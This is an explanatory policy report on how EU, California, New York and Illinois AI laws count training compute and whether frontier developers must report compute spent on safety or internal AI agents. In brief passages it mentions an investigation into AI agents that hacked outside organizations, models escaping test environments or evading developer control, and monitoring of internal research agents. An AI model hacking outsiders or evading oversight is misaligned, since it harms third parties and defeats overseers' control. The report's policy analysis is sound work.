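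In the hardware formula, a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Chips can do roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, so a company that uses the peak speed for the wrong format can be off by a factor of two. Utilization is the least certain input, typically between 20% and 60% for language models. Companies often calculate it from the number of tokens processed and the model's architecture. In that case, the two methods are not fully independent and could agree simply because both rely on the same token count.

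Erben and colleagues like the hardware method because it captures all the work on a set of chips and reveals little about the model. For the same reason, it can't divide that work by purpose. When several processes share a chip, current tools can't measure each one's utilization separately. A company that had to separate them would need to assign different chips to different kinds of work, possibly losing some efficiency. The architecture method can assign operations to particular training techniques, but it requires details about the model and its data that companies guard closely.

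The permitted error is also large compared with the compute most companies probably use for safety. Thirty percent of the made-up developer's reported total is 3.9% of its chip time for the year, nearly as much as the 4% it uses for all its safety research.

### How could a regulator check the figure?

Officials could compare the results of the two formulas and add an estimate based on electricity use. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible because the AI Office can already request the inputs. They suggest that a gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A company with a true total of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP could report half of it and fall below the threshold, and the gap would still look normal. The comparison also depends on inputs that the company supplies, so a company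 committing fraud could carefully falsify them to be consistent.

Cloud companies could provide outside evidence from billing records, which show how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks probably indicates a large training run, and more detailed activity records could help distinguish training from serving customers. Of all the checks in the study, this one would come closest to showing how a company divides its compute. However, it would not reveal the purpose of the computation, because a safety experiment can look just like a capabilities experiment from the outside.

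Using cloud records to check compliance also faces practical obstacles. Some AI developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider, or could split a training run among several providers. About three quarters of data centers are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act lets the AI Office demand cloud records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer these records as proof of compliance.

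A regulator could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but this would also cast suspicion on companies that had found more efficient training methods. To detect undeclared runs, the study discusses identity checks on large cloud customers, a register of big computing clusters, and protection for whistleblowers. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool. Monitoring built into chips could in theory catch both false and missing declarations, but the technology isn't ready.

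### Does compute spent on safety count?

Compute counts if it directly updates the model's parameters, and other compute mostly doesn't. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines has no exception for safety, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests adds to the total just as training it to write better code does. A provider could object that recital 111 of the AI Act covers only activities intended to enhance capabilities, and that refusing requests is not a capability. The EU's Court of Justice could agree with the provider, since the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will enforce the rules according to its own reading.

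Casper and colleagues think accounting rules should avoid discouraging this kind of work. Their paper was not written for any particular law. It sets out seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs of a project, including abandoned branches and teacher models.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got for free from others.
3. Let developers leave out activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, if they don't also improve capabilities.
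4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemized report that somebody can audit.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The first principle is much broader than the Commission's rule. Casper and colleagues argue that under a narrower rule, developers will move work into whichever activities are exempt. Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned branches because, in their view, these advance the field in general rather than a particular model. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to predict what a model can do. The broader count is more informative for someone who wants to know what a company used its chips for, although Casper and colleagues concede that basic research shared among several models would remain a gray area.

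The third principle comes closer than anything else in these accounting schemes to separating safety from capabilities. Its examples are removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training models to refuse criminal requests, and testing them for national security risks. The three approaches differ less in practice than in principle.

| Safety work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
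|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Counts | Counts | Exempt |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Does not count | Does not count | Exempt |
| Filtering harmful material from the data | Not specified | Does not count | Exempt |
| Research that teaches people how models fail | Does not count | Does not count | Exempt |

The exemptions in the last column apply only if the developer can justify them. The clear disagreement is over training that changes the model itself. Erben and colleagues warn against exempting it because safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and it is often hard to tell the two effects apart. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to make it less harmful, but the same ratings also make it more useful. Casper and colleagues recognize this problem, and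 the related one of "safetywashing", or presenting capabilities work as safety work. They would exempt an activity only if the developer gives a rigorous, auditable justification that it reduces risk without adding capabilities. Much of the training that developers call safety work would probably fail that test.

The Commission's rule probably does little to discourage safety training at present. Erben and colleagues estimate that all the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. An increase of that size would rarely push a model over the threshold, and it is well within the 30% margin. Frontier developers' models are so far above 10^25 FLOP that exempting safety training would not bring them back under. This could change if safety training comes to require more compute. DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's compute after pre-training,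 mainly to improve the model's reasoning, and a developer might one day use a similar share to make a model safer.

The itemized report needed to claim the exemption would be more useful than the exemption itself. A developer would have to state how much compute it used purely to reduce risk and defend that figure to an auditor. Neither the EU's notification nor its documentation form includes such a figure. The developer would have a reason to make it as large as possible, since every exempt operation lowers its total. A company that published the share of its compute used for safety would also have a reason to inflate it.

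Suppose the made-up developer used 1% of its final run to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, and an auditor accepted all of it as exempt. The Commission's total would still be 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, because the change is too small to show at two significant figures. The itemized report would list the refusal training separately, at 0.1% of the year's chip time. It would not list the 4% that went to safety research, except for any of that research the developer did as part of building this model.

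## Does the EU Code of Practice ask what resources go to safety?

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to give the people who manage risk enough staff, money and compute. They must describe some of these resources to the AI Office. They don't have to say how much compute those people get, or what share of the company's total it is.

The chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk. Three working groups, chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, wrote it. Signatories produce two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework explains how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks across all its models. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The Model Report explains why the company considers the risks of one model acceptable. It is normally due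 by the time the model goes on the market.

### What companies must provide, and what they must report

Under Measure 8.2, signatories must ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models" and must include staff, money, access to information, and compute. A company therefore can't meet the requirement by hiring safety staff without giving them compute. But the measure sets no minimum amount or percentage. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had said that readers should not expect key performance indicators in the final version.

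It is debatable whether the framework has to mention these resources. It must explain how the company allocates responsibility for risk, which is different from allocating resources. It must also contain a high-level description of the company's "processes and measures for systemic risk assessment and mitigation". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, interprets that phrase as covering only Commitments 2 to 6 of the chapter, which would leave out Measure 8.2. The chapter's glossary supports a broader reading, because it counts Commitments 7 to 10 as "governance mitigations". On that reading, a framework should describe how the company allocates resources, but a sentence saying that the board reviews the safety budget every year would probably be enough.

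The rules are more specific for the teams that test models. Appendix 3.4 entitles them to "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long tests, parallel runs and repeats. A model that gets too little computing time on a hard task may fail it and look safer than it is. The teams must also have enough staff and engineering help to find software bugs that lower a model's scores. The only number is for time, with at least 20 business days considered appropriate for most risks and test methods. Independent outside evaluators are also entitled to adequate resources.

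Companies must both provide resources for evaluations and report them in the Model Report, which must describe "the access and other resources provided" to internal and external evaluators. External evaluators may send their part directly to the AI Office. The compute budget is one of those resources, so a company should describe it, but it can choose how. The made-up developer could write that its team had enough compute to run every planned test three times. A figure in chip-hours would be more informative, though it would still cover only the testing of one model. The AI Office could reasonably expect more detail from a frontier developer, since the chapter ties the level of detail to the level of risk.

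Signatories also agree to provide appropriate resources for tracking and reporting serious incidents. Their incident reports cover the causes, the harm and the company's response, but not those resources.

| What the company provides | Amount required | Where it reports this |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, money, information and compute for people who manage systemic risk | "Appropriate" | Framework, at most in general terms |
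| Compute, staff and engineering help for evaluators | "Adequate" | Model Report, as a description |
| Time for evaluations | At least 20 business days in most cases | Model Report, as a description |
| Resources for handling serious incidents | "Appropriate" | No specific place |

The public may see none of this. Signatories publish summaries of the two documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office sees more but has to rely on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter to EU leaders that calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including claims about compute use.

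### Does a signatory have to know its own safety share?

A company that doesn't have to report its safety share might still have to know it. Its board can hardly oversee the allocation of compute, or judge whether it is appropriate (defined in the glossary as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk), without knowing how much the risk managers get. Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk management, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they are following the chapter. Showing this would be hard for a company that didn't know how much compute its risk managers used.

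By this argument, a signatory should know how much compute it gives to safety, but it doesn't need to know what share of its total compute that is. Measure 8.2 compares the resources with the risks, not with the rest of the company's compute. The made-up developer's board could decide that 1,000 chips were enough to test the company's models without asking what the other 99,000 were doing. In practice, any developer knows roughly how much compute it has and could easily work out the percentage, but the code doesn't require it to.

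A bigger problem is that the amount would mostly leave out research on how to align models the company has yet to build, which makes up much of what people usually call safety research. The measure is about people who manage the systemic risks of the company's models, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reads it the same way. Their job includes testing models for dangerous capabilities. It also includes screening users' requests, which the chapter gives as an example of a safety mitigation.

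Risk management can overlap with safety research. The chapter's examples of mitigations include emerging techniques for making a model's reasoning transparent, and its recitals encourage companies to advance the state of the art in safety. If a signatory could make the risks of its next model acceptable only by inventing such a technique, the research would count as risk management. But the chapter does not require companies to fund alignment research in general.

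Suppose 1,000 of the made-up developer's 4,000 safety chips test its current models and the other 3,000 do long-term alignment research. Of the 40,000 chips that serve customers, 2,000 run filters that screen requests for dangerous content. Risk management then uses 3% of the developer's compute and safety research uses 4%, but only the chips that test current models, 1% of the total, count toward both. If the developer moved all its alignment chips to a capabilities team, its safety research share would fall to 1%. Its risk management share would stay at 3%, and its board could still truthfully say that it had provided appropriate resources under Measure 8.2.

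The chapter adds to the confusion by suggesting that companies give "ownership" of systemic risk to executives who also run the activities that create it, such as the head of research. On a literal reading, all of the research department's compute then goes to someone responsible for risk. The measure presumably covers only the compute that the head of research needs for managing risk, but a company that wanted a large figure could use the literal reading to justify counting more.

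### Internal use and automated AI research

Signatories must tell the AI Office more about AI labor than about compute, but they can describe it without giving figures. The Code's Safety and Security chapter defines the "use" of a model to include use by the company that built it. Signatories agree not to continue developing, releasing or using a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so this commitment covers research agents used inside the company as well as products.

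The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". A company whose AI agents write training code for the next model would have to disclose this. The company must also outline any new safeguards it plans and the techniques and assets, including other AI systems, that it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months.

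These descriptions come close to separating the two kinds of AI labor, since oversight and evaluation are mostly safety work and much of development is capabilities work. But the developer doesn't have to count tokens, agent-hours or chips. A developer with 10,000 agents on development and ten on oversight could give the same description as one with the opposite numbers.

The chapter treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and it can arise when a model is "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". For each of the four, signatories must define measurable levels of capability and estimate in the framework when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached. The AI Office could therefore receive a company's forecast of when its models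 will reach a higher level of loss-of-control risk, but it won't learn how many chips the company is using to get there.

The timing of the reports is a weakness. Signatories must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the first Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market, so a company that keeps a model for its own researchers has no deadline for one. After release, a company must normally update the reports for its most capable models on the market every six months, and sooner if a change in how it uses a model undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. METR added a separate section on "internal use risk reports" to its template in November 2025, when it revised the template to draw on California's new law as well.

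Regulators are already dealing with incidents that started inside companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations. The case raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Both companies have signed the code, which commits them, throughout a model's life, to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that the model was involved. Uuk notes that in November 2026 the AI Office also presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of recent developments, including the automation of AI research.

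### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that the first group of signatories included 26 companies. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories and one partial signatory.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
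| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Announced that it would not sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

The European Commission also lets developers without a model with systemic risk sign the chapter, so a company on the list doesn't necessarily have one. The duties about resources generally have no practical effect for those developers.

xAI's choice is unusual. It accepted the chapter on risk management but not the one with the form for training compute and energy, so it has to document those under the looser wording of the Act's Annex XI. Meta has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and it has made no commitment to provide resources under Measure 8.2.

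### What the published frameworks say about compute

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the public summary of its EU framework and its framework under California law. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as responsible for complying with the code and assigns oversight of systemic risk to the subsidiary's board. The document does not state how many staff or how much compute the people managing those risks receive. It mentions allocating resources only in connection with information security, where OpenAI says it follows a "risk-based approach". The unredacted framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may include more detail.

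The risk process in OpenAI's framework applies to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, when the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

The core components of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are dangerous capability levels, ways to detect them, plans to reduce the risk, and the involvement of outsiders. They do not include resources for safety.

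The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the frameworks of five American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) with the code's measures, including 8.2. Its entries describe who approves a release and who oversees the decision, but give no amount of compute for safety. xAI said it intended to publish information on "Internal AI Usage", possibly with redactions, which could give some information about AI labor. The comparison dates from November 2025, and some of the companies have since revised their frameworks.

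METR's template gives developers little reason to be more precise. The August 2025 version has blanks for a company's probability of reaching a higher risk level, including the 10th and 90th percentiles. But the section on resources for evaluators repeats the code's phrase about adequate compute budgets and has no blank for an amount. It does suggest telling evaluators whether anyone spent at least one full-time week getting the model to do its best on complex tasks, but that measures human labor, and only for one part of testing.

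The Future of Life Institute's comparison contains one figure for safety resources, a headcount from the Chinese developer Z.ai of 20 to 30 full-time technical staff on its safety teams. Z.ai is not on the Commission's list of signatories, and the institute could not find a published safety framework from the company.

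## Which developers do the California and New York laws cover?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislature first passed a test based on the cost of training a model, then replaced it.

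### California's two tests

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad set of data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the threshold by training in an integer format.

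The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". A model that starts at 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP therefore becomes a frontier model if its developer later adds 0.3 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning. The law gives little other guidance on how to count, whereas the European Commission has detailed guidelines. If a training run took 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and generating private data for it took another 0.3 × 10^26, the Commission would count 1.2 × 10^26. California probably wouldn't count the data, which would leave the model under the threshold.

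A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that keeps such a model only for its own researchers is still a frontier developer in California, whereas the EU AI Act may not cover the model.

The same wording suggests that the company must use that much compute itself. A firm that uses 10^24 FLOP to adapt another company's model, which was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, is probably not a frontier developer, even though the adapted model is over the threshold. The threshold also applies to each model separately, so the law would not cover a company that trained ten unrelated models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, even though it would use 9 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

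A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner. A frontier developer that sells nothing is therefore still a large one if its parent company had more than $500 million in revenue. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a frontier AI framework and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state.

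The California Legislature says in its findings that it wanted to track the most advanced AI systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It adds that smaller companies' models may eventually pose catastrophic risks too, and the state may then need more legislation.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions and recommend any changes to the legislature. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department should aim for definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can often verify revenue, because many companies publish audited accounts, but training compute is hard to verify because developers of the largest models seldom publish it.

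### New York's cost test

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's lawmakers used the same two thresholds in the RAISE Act, which both houses passed on 12 June 2025.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a frontier model to exceed both numbers. It defined "compute cost" as the cost of the final training run at the "average published market prices of cloud compute" in the United States when training began. The developer would make a reasonable assessment of that price and then calculate:

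Compute cost = chips × hours × average published price per chip-hour

For the made-up developer's final run, at $2 per chip-hour, this gives:

40,000 × 2,190 × $2 ≈ $175 million

At the prices of $1.50 to $3 that Denain and Wu assumed, the model's cost is between $131 million and $263 million. It exceeds the $100 million threshold at any price above $1.14.

What the developer actually paid does not affect this calculation. A company that owned its chips or had negotiated a large discount would use the same published prices as everyone else. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, calls the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope". It was generous, since developers would do the assessment themselves, but it was not entirely clear, because the bill did not specify whether to average cloud companies' prices for long contracts or their higher prices for short rentals. For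 a model near the threshold, that choice could decide whether the law applied.

Over time, the cost test would also have exempted models trained with more and more operations. If the made-up developer trained the same model with 8-bit numbers, which chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, it would need half the chip-hours. The compute cost would fall to $88 million, and the model would no longer be a frontier model even though training it took just as many operations. Better and cheaper chips would have the same effect. Such a test keeps the law focused on the most expensive models without amendments, but a model isn't any less dangerous because the chips that trained it got cheaper.

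Developers would have calculated their compute cost to find out whether they had to comply with the bill, but they would not have had to report it to the state. The figure left out experiments and unreleased models, so it would have covered the same narrow part of a company's compute as the FLOP total.

### The rule on distilled models

The June bill also covered some distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if the larger model was one and the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. The version its sponsors introduced in the New York State Senate had no $5 million minimum.

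Suppose the made-up developer uses its big model to teach a smaller one, whose own training takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilization, that is 5.6 million chip-hours, or about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour. Under the June bill, the developer would have needed a safety and security protocol for the small model before releasing it. Under the current law, the small model isn't a frontier model because its training compute is far below 10^26 FLOP.

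The rule would have been less effective against a company that only distilled other companies' models. The bill's duties applied to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. One ordinary frontier model was enough to meet both conditions, but a company that made only distilled models at $11 million each would have had to make ten before the duties applied.

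### How revenue replaced cost

New York's governor can negotiate "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs a bill and the legislature agrees to pass a second bill that changes it. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Governor Hochul first proposed replacing almost all of the RAISE Act with the text of SB 53. Legislators won back some stricter provisions, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the cost test.

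Governor Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, quote her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, points out that the signed statute still contained the compute-cost thresholds because the amendment had not yet passed.

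Lawmakers introduced the amendment, S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, on 6 January 2026. It passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which relies on a law firm's alert. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, about 19 March, so its $100 million cost test appears to have been nominally in force for roughly a week. The amendment repealed that text and moved the start date to January 2027. Some law firms' pages still describe the test, but no developer has to apply it now.

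The definitions in the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word, and they also count compute used in later fine-tuning and the revenue of affiliates. The New York act adds exemptions for academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, and for Empire AI, a public research computing consortium. It applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state.

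MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that this limit could protect the act from a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how far states can burden interstate trade. The limit probably excludes few commercial models, since nearly all have users in New York. But if a company trained and ran a research model only in Texas, for staff who were all in California, the model could fall outside the New York law while the company remained covered in California.

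### What was lost with the cost test

According to City & State, the revenue test may miss two groups that the cost test would have covered: developers with plenty of venture capital but little revenue, and foreign companies, such as Chinese ones, that tend to earn less. Those that pass 10^26 FLOP are still frontier developers, but without $500 million in revenue they don't have the duties of large frontier developers.

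The loss is clearest for companies that do only research. The made-up developer uses 40,000 chips to serve customers, which at $2 per chip-hour costs about $700 million a year. If its customers pay at least that much, it is a large frontier developer. Suppose it closes its public service and moves those chips to research, which raises research from 50% to 90% of its compute. After a calendar year without revenue, it is no longer a large frontier developer and can stop publishing a framework. Under the June bill, it would have remained a large developer because it had already spent more than $100 million on training.

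This is inconvenient for anyone who wants to know how developers divide their compute, because a company that uses all of its compute for research is one of the most interesting to ask.

The loss may be fairly small for Chinese companies. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that MiniMax and Z.ai spent only about $32 million and $27 million on the final training runs of their released models over about a year. Using American cloud prices might have raised those figures, but each figure would have had to more than triple to reach $100 million. A much larger Chinese developer could have met the test.

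The revenue test also has a time lag. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. But revenue is much easier to check than compute cost. A regulator can start from a company's accounts, whereas a compute-cost figure depends on the developer's own records of its chips and hours and on the prices it chooses for the calculation.

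| Test | The made-up developer's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations (SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act) | 1.25 × 10^26 | Frontier developer |
| More than $500 million in revenue (SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act) | About $700 million, if customers cover the cost of their chips | Large frontier developer |
| More than $100 million in compute cost (June 2025 bill) | $131–263 million | Large developer |
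| More than $5 million for a distilled model (June 2025 bill) | $8–17 million | The small model is also a frontier model |

### Which models are above 10^26 now?

At least two models had passed the threshold by the time California enacted SB 53, so descriptions of the law that say no model has passed it are out of date. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) identifies the first as Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Its successor, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and is the largest training run Epoch AI has estimated.

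OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may well be over the threshold too. If the chips in Epoch AI's cost estimate for that model were H100s running at 30% to 40% utilization, the total compute would be between 0.9 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Newer models have probably gone much higher, but the evidence is weaker. On LessWrong, a discussion forum, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for what is "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The figure in *My picture of the present in AI* is similar and comes from the hardware method. It assumes that a leading company could devote the equivalent of 200,000 H100s to one run for three months, using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization:

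200,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 7.9 × 10^6 × 0.40 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The calculation shows what a company with that many chips could train. It isn't evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI did, and neither state requires them to publish the number.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its conservative scenario had 10 models by the start of 2027, and its aggressive scenario had 80. The projection covers only publicly known models and counts all versions from one large training run as a single model. The state laws also cover models that companies never announce, so the number of frontier models could be higher.

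The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, 10^26 FLOP will soon be an ordinary amount for a training run, and it will be mainly the revenue test that separates the leading companies from the rest. Lawmakers could prevent this by raising the compute threshold, and California's annual review gives them an opportunity to do so.

### Illinois adopts the same tests

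Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and counts later training and affiliates' revenue in the same way. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common model for state regulation.

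The Illinois law applies to large frontier developers in two stages. From 1 January 2027, they must have a current disclosure statement identifying the company and its main owners in order to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a frontier AI framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires an independent auditor.

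A company that reaches the revenue threshold later gets 90 days before the audit duty begins. If the made-up developer first earned more than $500 million in 2028, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and would need an auditor from the start of April.

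## What do the California and New York laws make developers report?

California's SB 53 requires developers to produce a safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports. None of these documents has to include a compute figure, although compute helps decide whether the law applies. From 1 January 2027, New York will require nearly the same documents, plus a statement about who owns the company.

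### The published framework

A frontier AI framework describes how a developer manages "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three kinds of conduct by the model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user.

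The law lists ten topics for the framework, including the capability levels at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards for such models, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. Anyone can read the framework on the developer's website, and the developer must review it at least once a year.

Two of the topics relate indirectly to resources. One is the "internal governance practices" that ensure the developer carries out its plans. A developer could mention staff and compute here, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU code's Measure 8.2, which requires signatories to give their risk managers enough of both. The other is how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so a developer needs its own measure, such as tokens, agent-hours, or the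 number of staff with access. This seems to be the only place in SB 53 where the amount of AI labor matters, and the developer doesn't have to disclose the measure or the amount.

The frameworks that developers have published add little information about compute for managing risk. OpenAI's framework, which it uses for both California and the EU, does not give an amount, and neither does the Future of Life Institute's comparison of five American developers.

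A company that put a figure in its framework would have to honor it, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks. If the made-up developer wrote that safety would get 8% of its research compute, its current share, and then delivered 2%, California's attorney general could sue. No such law covered OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20%.

The developer could simply lower the figure, though, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It might also risk the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, because its 4,000 safety chips cost about $70 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025).

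Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. A company that wanted to withhold a compute figure would probably claim it was a trade secret. Developers must describe and justify each redaction, where they can do so safely, and keep the full text for five years.

### The transparency report

When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on its use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put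 all of this in a system card, which many companies already publish with a new model.

The list does not include training compute, so the public report California requires can leave it out. The EU collects that figure but doesn't make it public. A reader of a California report can infer at most that the developer believes the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Even that is uncertain, because companies also publish system cards for smaller models.

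A developer must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. The made-up developer could therefore run its best model internally as a research agent for a year, and let an outside laboratory test it, without publishing anything about it beyond the general framework.

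### Summaries of the risks from internal use

SB 53 covers such models through a separate, confidential channel. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The law doesn't specify the summary's contents or length. Since it covers "any assessment", a company that made no assessment in a given quarter would apparently have nothing to send. The company could hardly avoid making any assessments, because its framework has to describe how it assesses these risks, but it decides how often to make them.

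The developer also largely controls the schedule. The default is every three months, but the developer can specify "another reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, and the law doesn't require the office to approve the change. Companies submit their summaries through an online portal that members of the public can also use to report incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

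Few people will read the summaries, because the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act, which lets citizens request government documents. The legislature said that publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. That makes sense for a description of how an agent might get past a company's monitoring, but it is less convincing for a percentage like the 6% that Anthropic has already published.

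Politics also helps explain why the summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill required developers to disclose their internal-use assessments to the public. The California Assembly analysis lists the switch to confidential summaries among the late amendments.

The summaries might not reach much of the government either. SB 53 lets the office and the attorney general send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. Starting in 2027, the office must also write an annual report for the legislature and the governor, but only about incidents.

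A summary might mention compute or AI labor if the company's assessment depended on them. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include faster AI research in itself, so a company would have to discuss it only as a possible cause of a listed risk, such as a model escaping control.

Suppose 10,000 of the made-up developer's research chips run agents that write code for its next model, and 500 of its 4,000 safety chips run a system that monitors those agents. In its summary, the developer could truthfully describe the agents' work and the monitoring, and conclude that the risk of a catastrophe is low, without saying how many chips it uses for either. If it doubled the number of agents without adding monitoring, its assessment of the risk ought to change, because each agent would get less oversight. But if it moved the other 3,500 safety chips to capabilities work, it could send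 in the same summary as before. The state would learn about safety resources only to the extent that they helped control models already in use.

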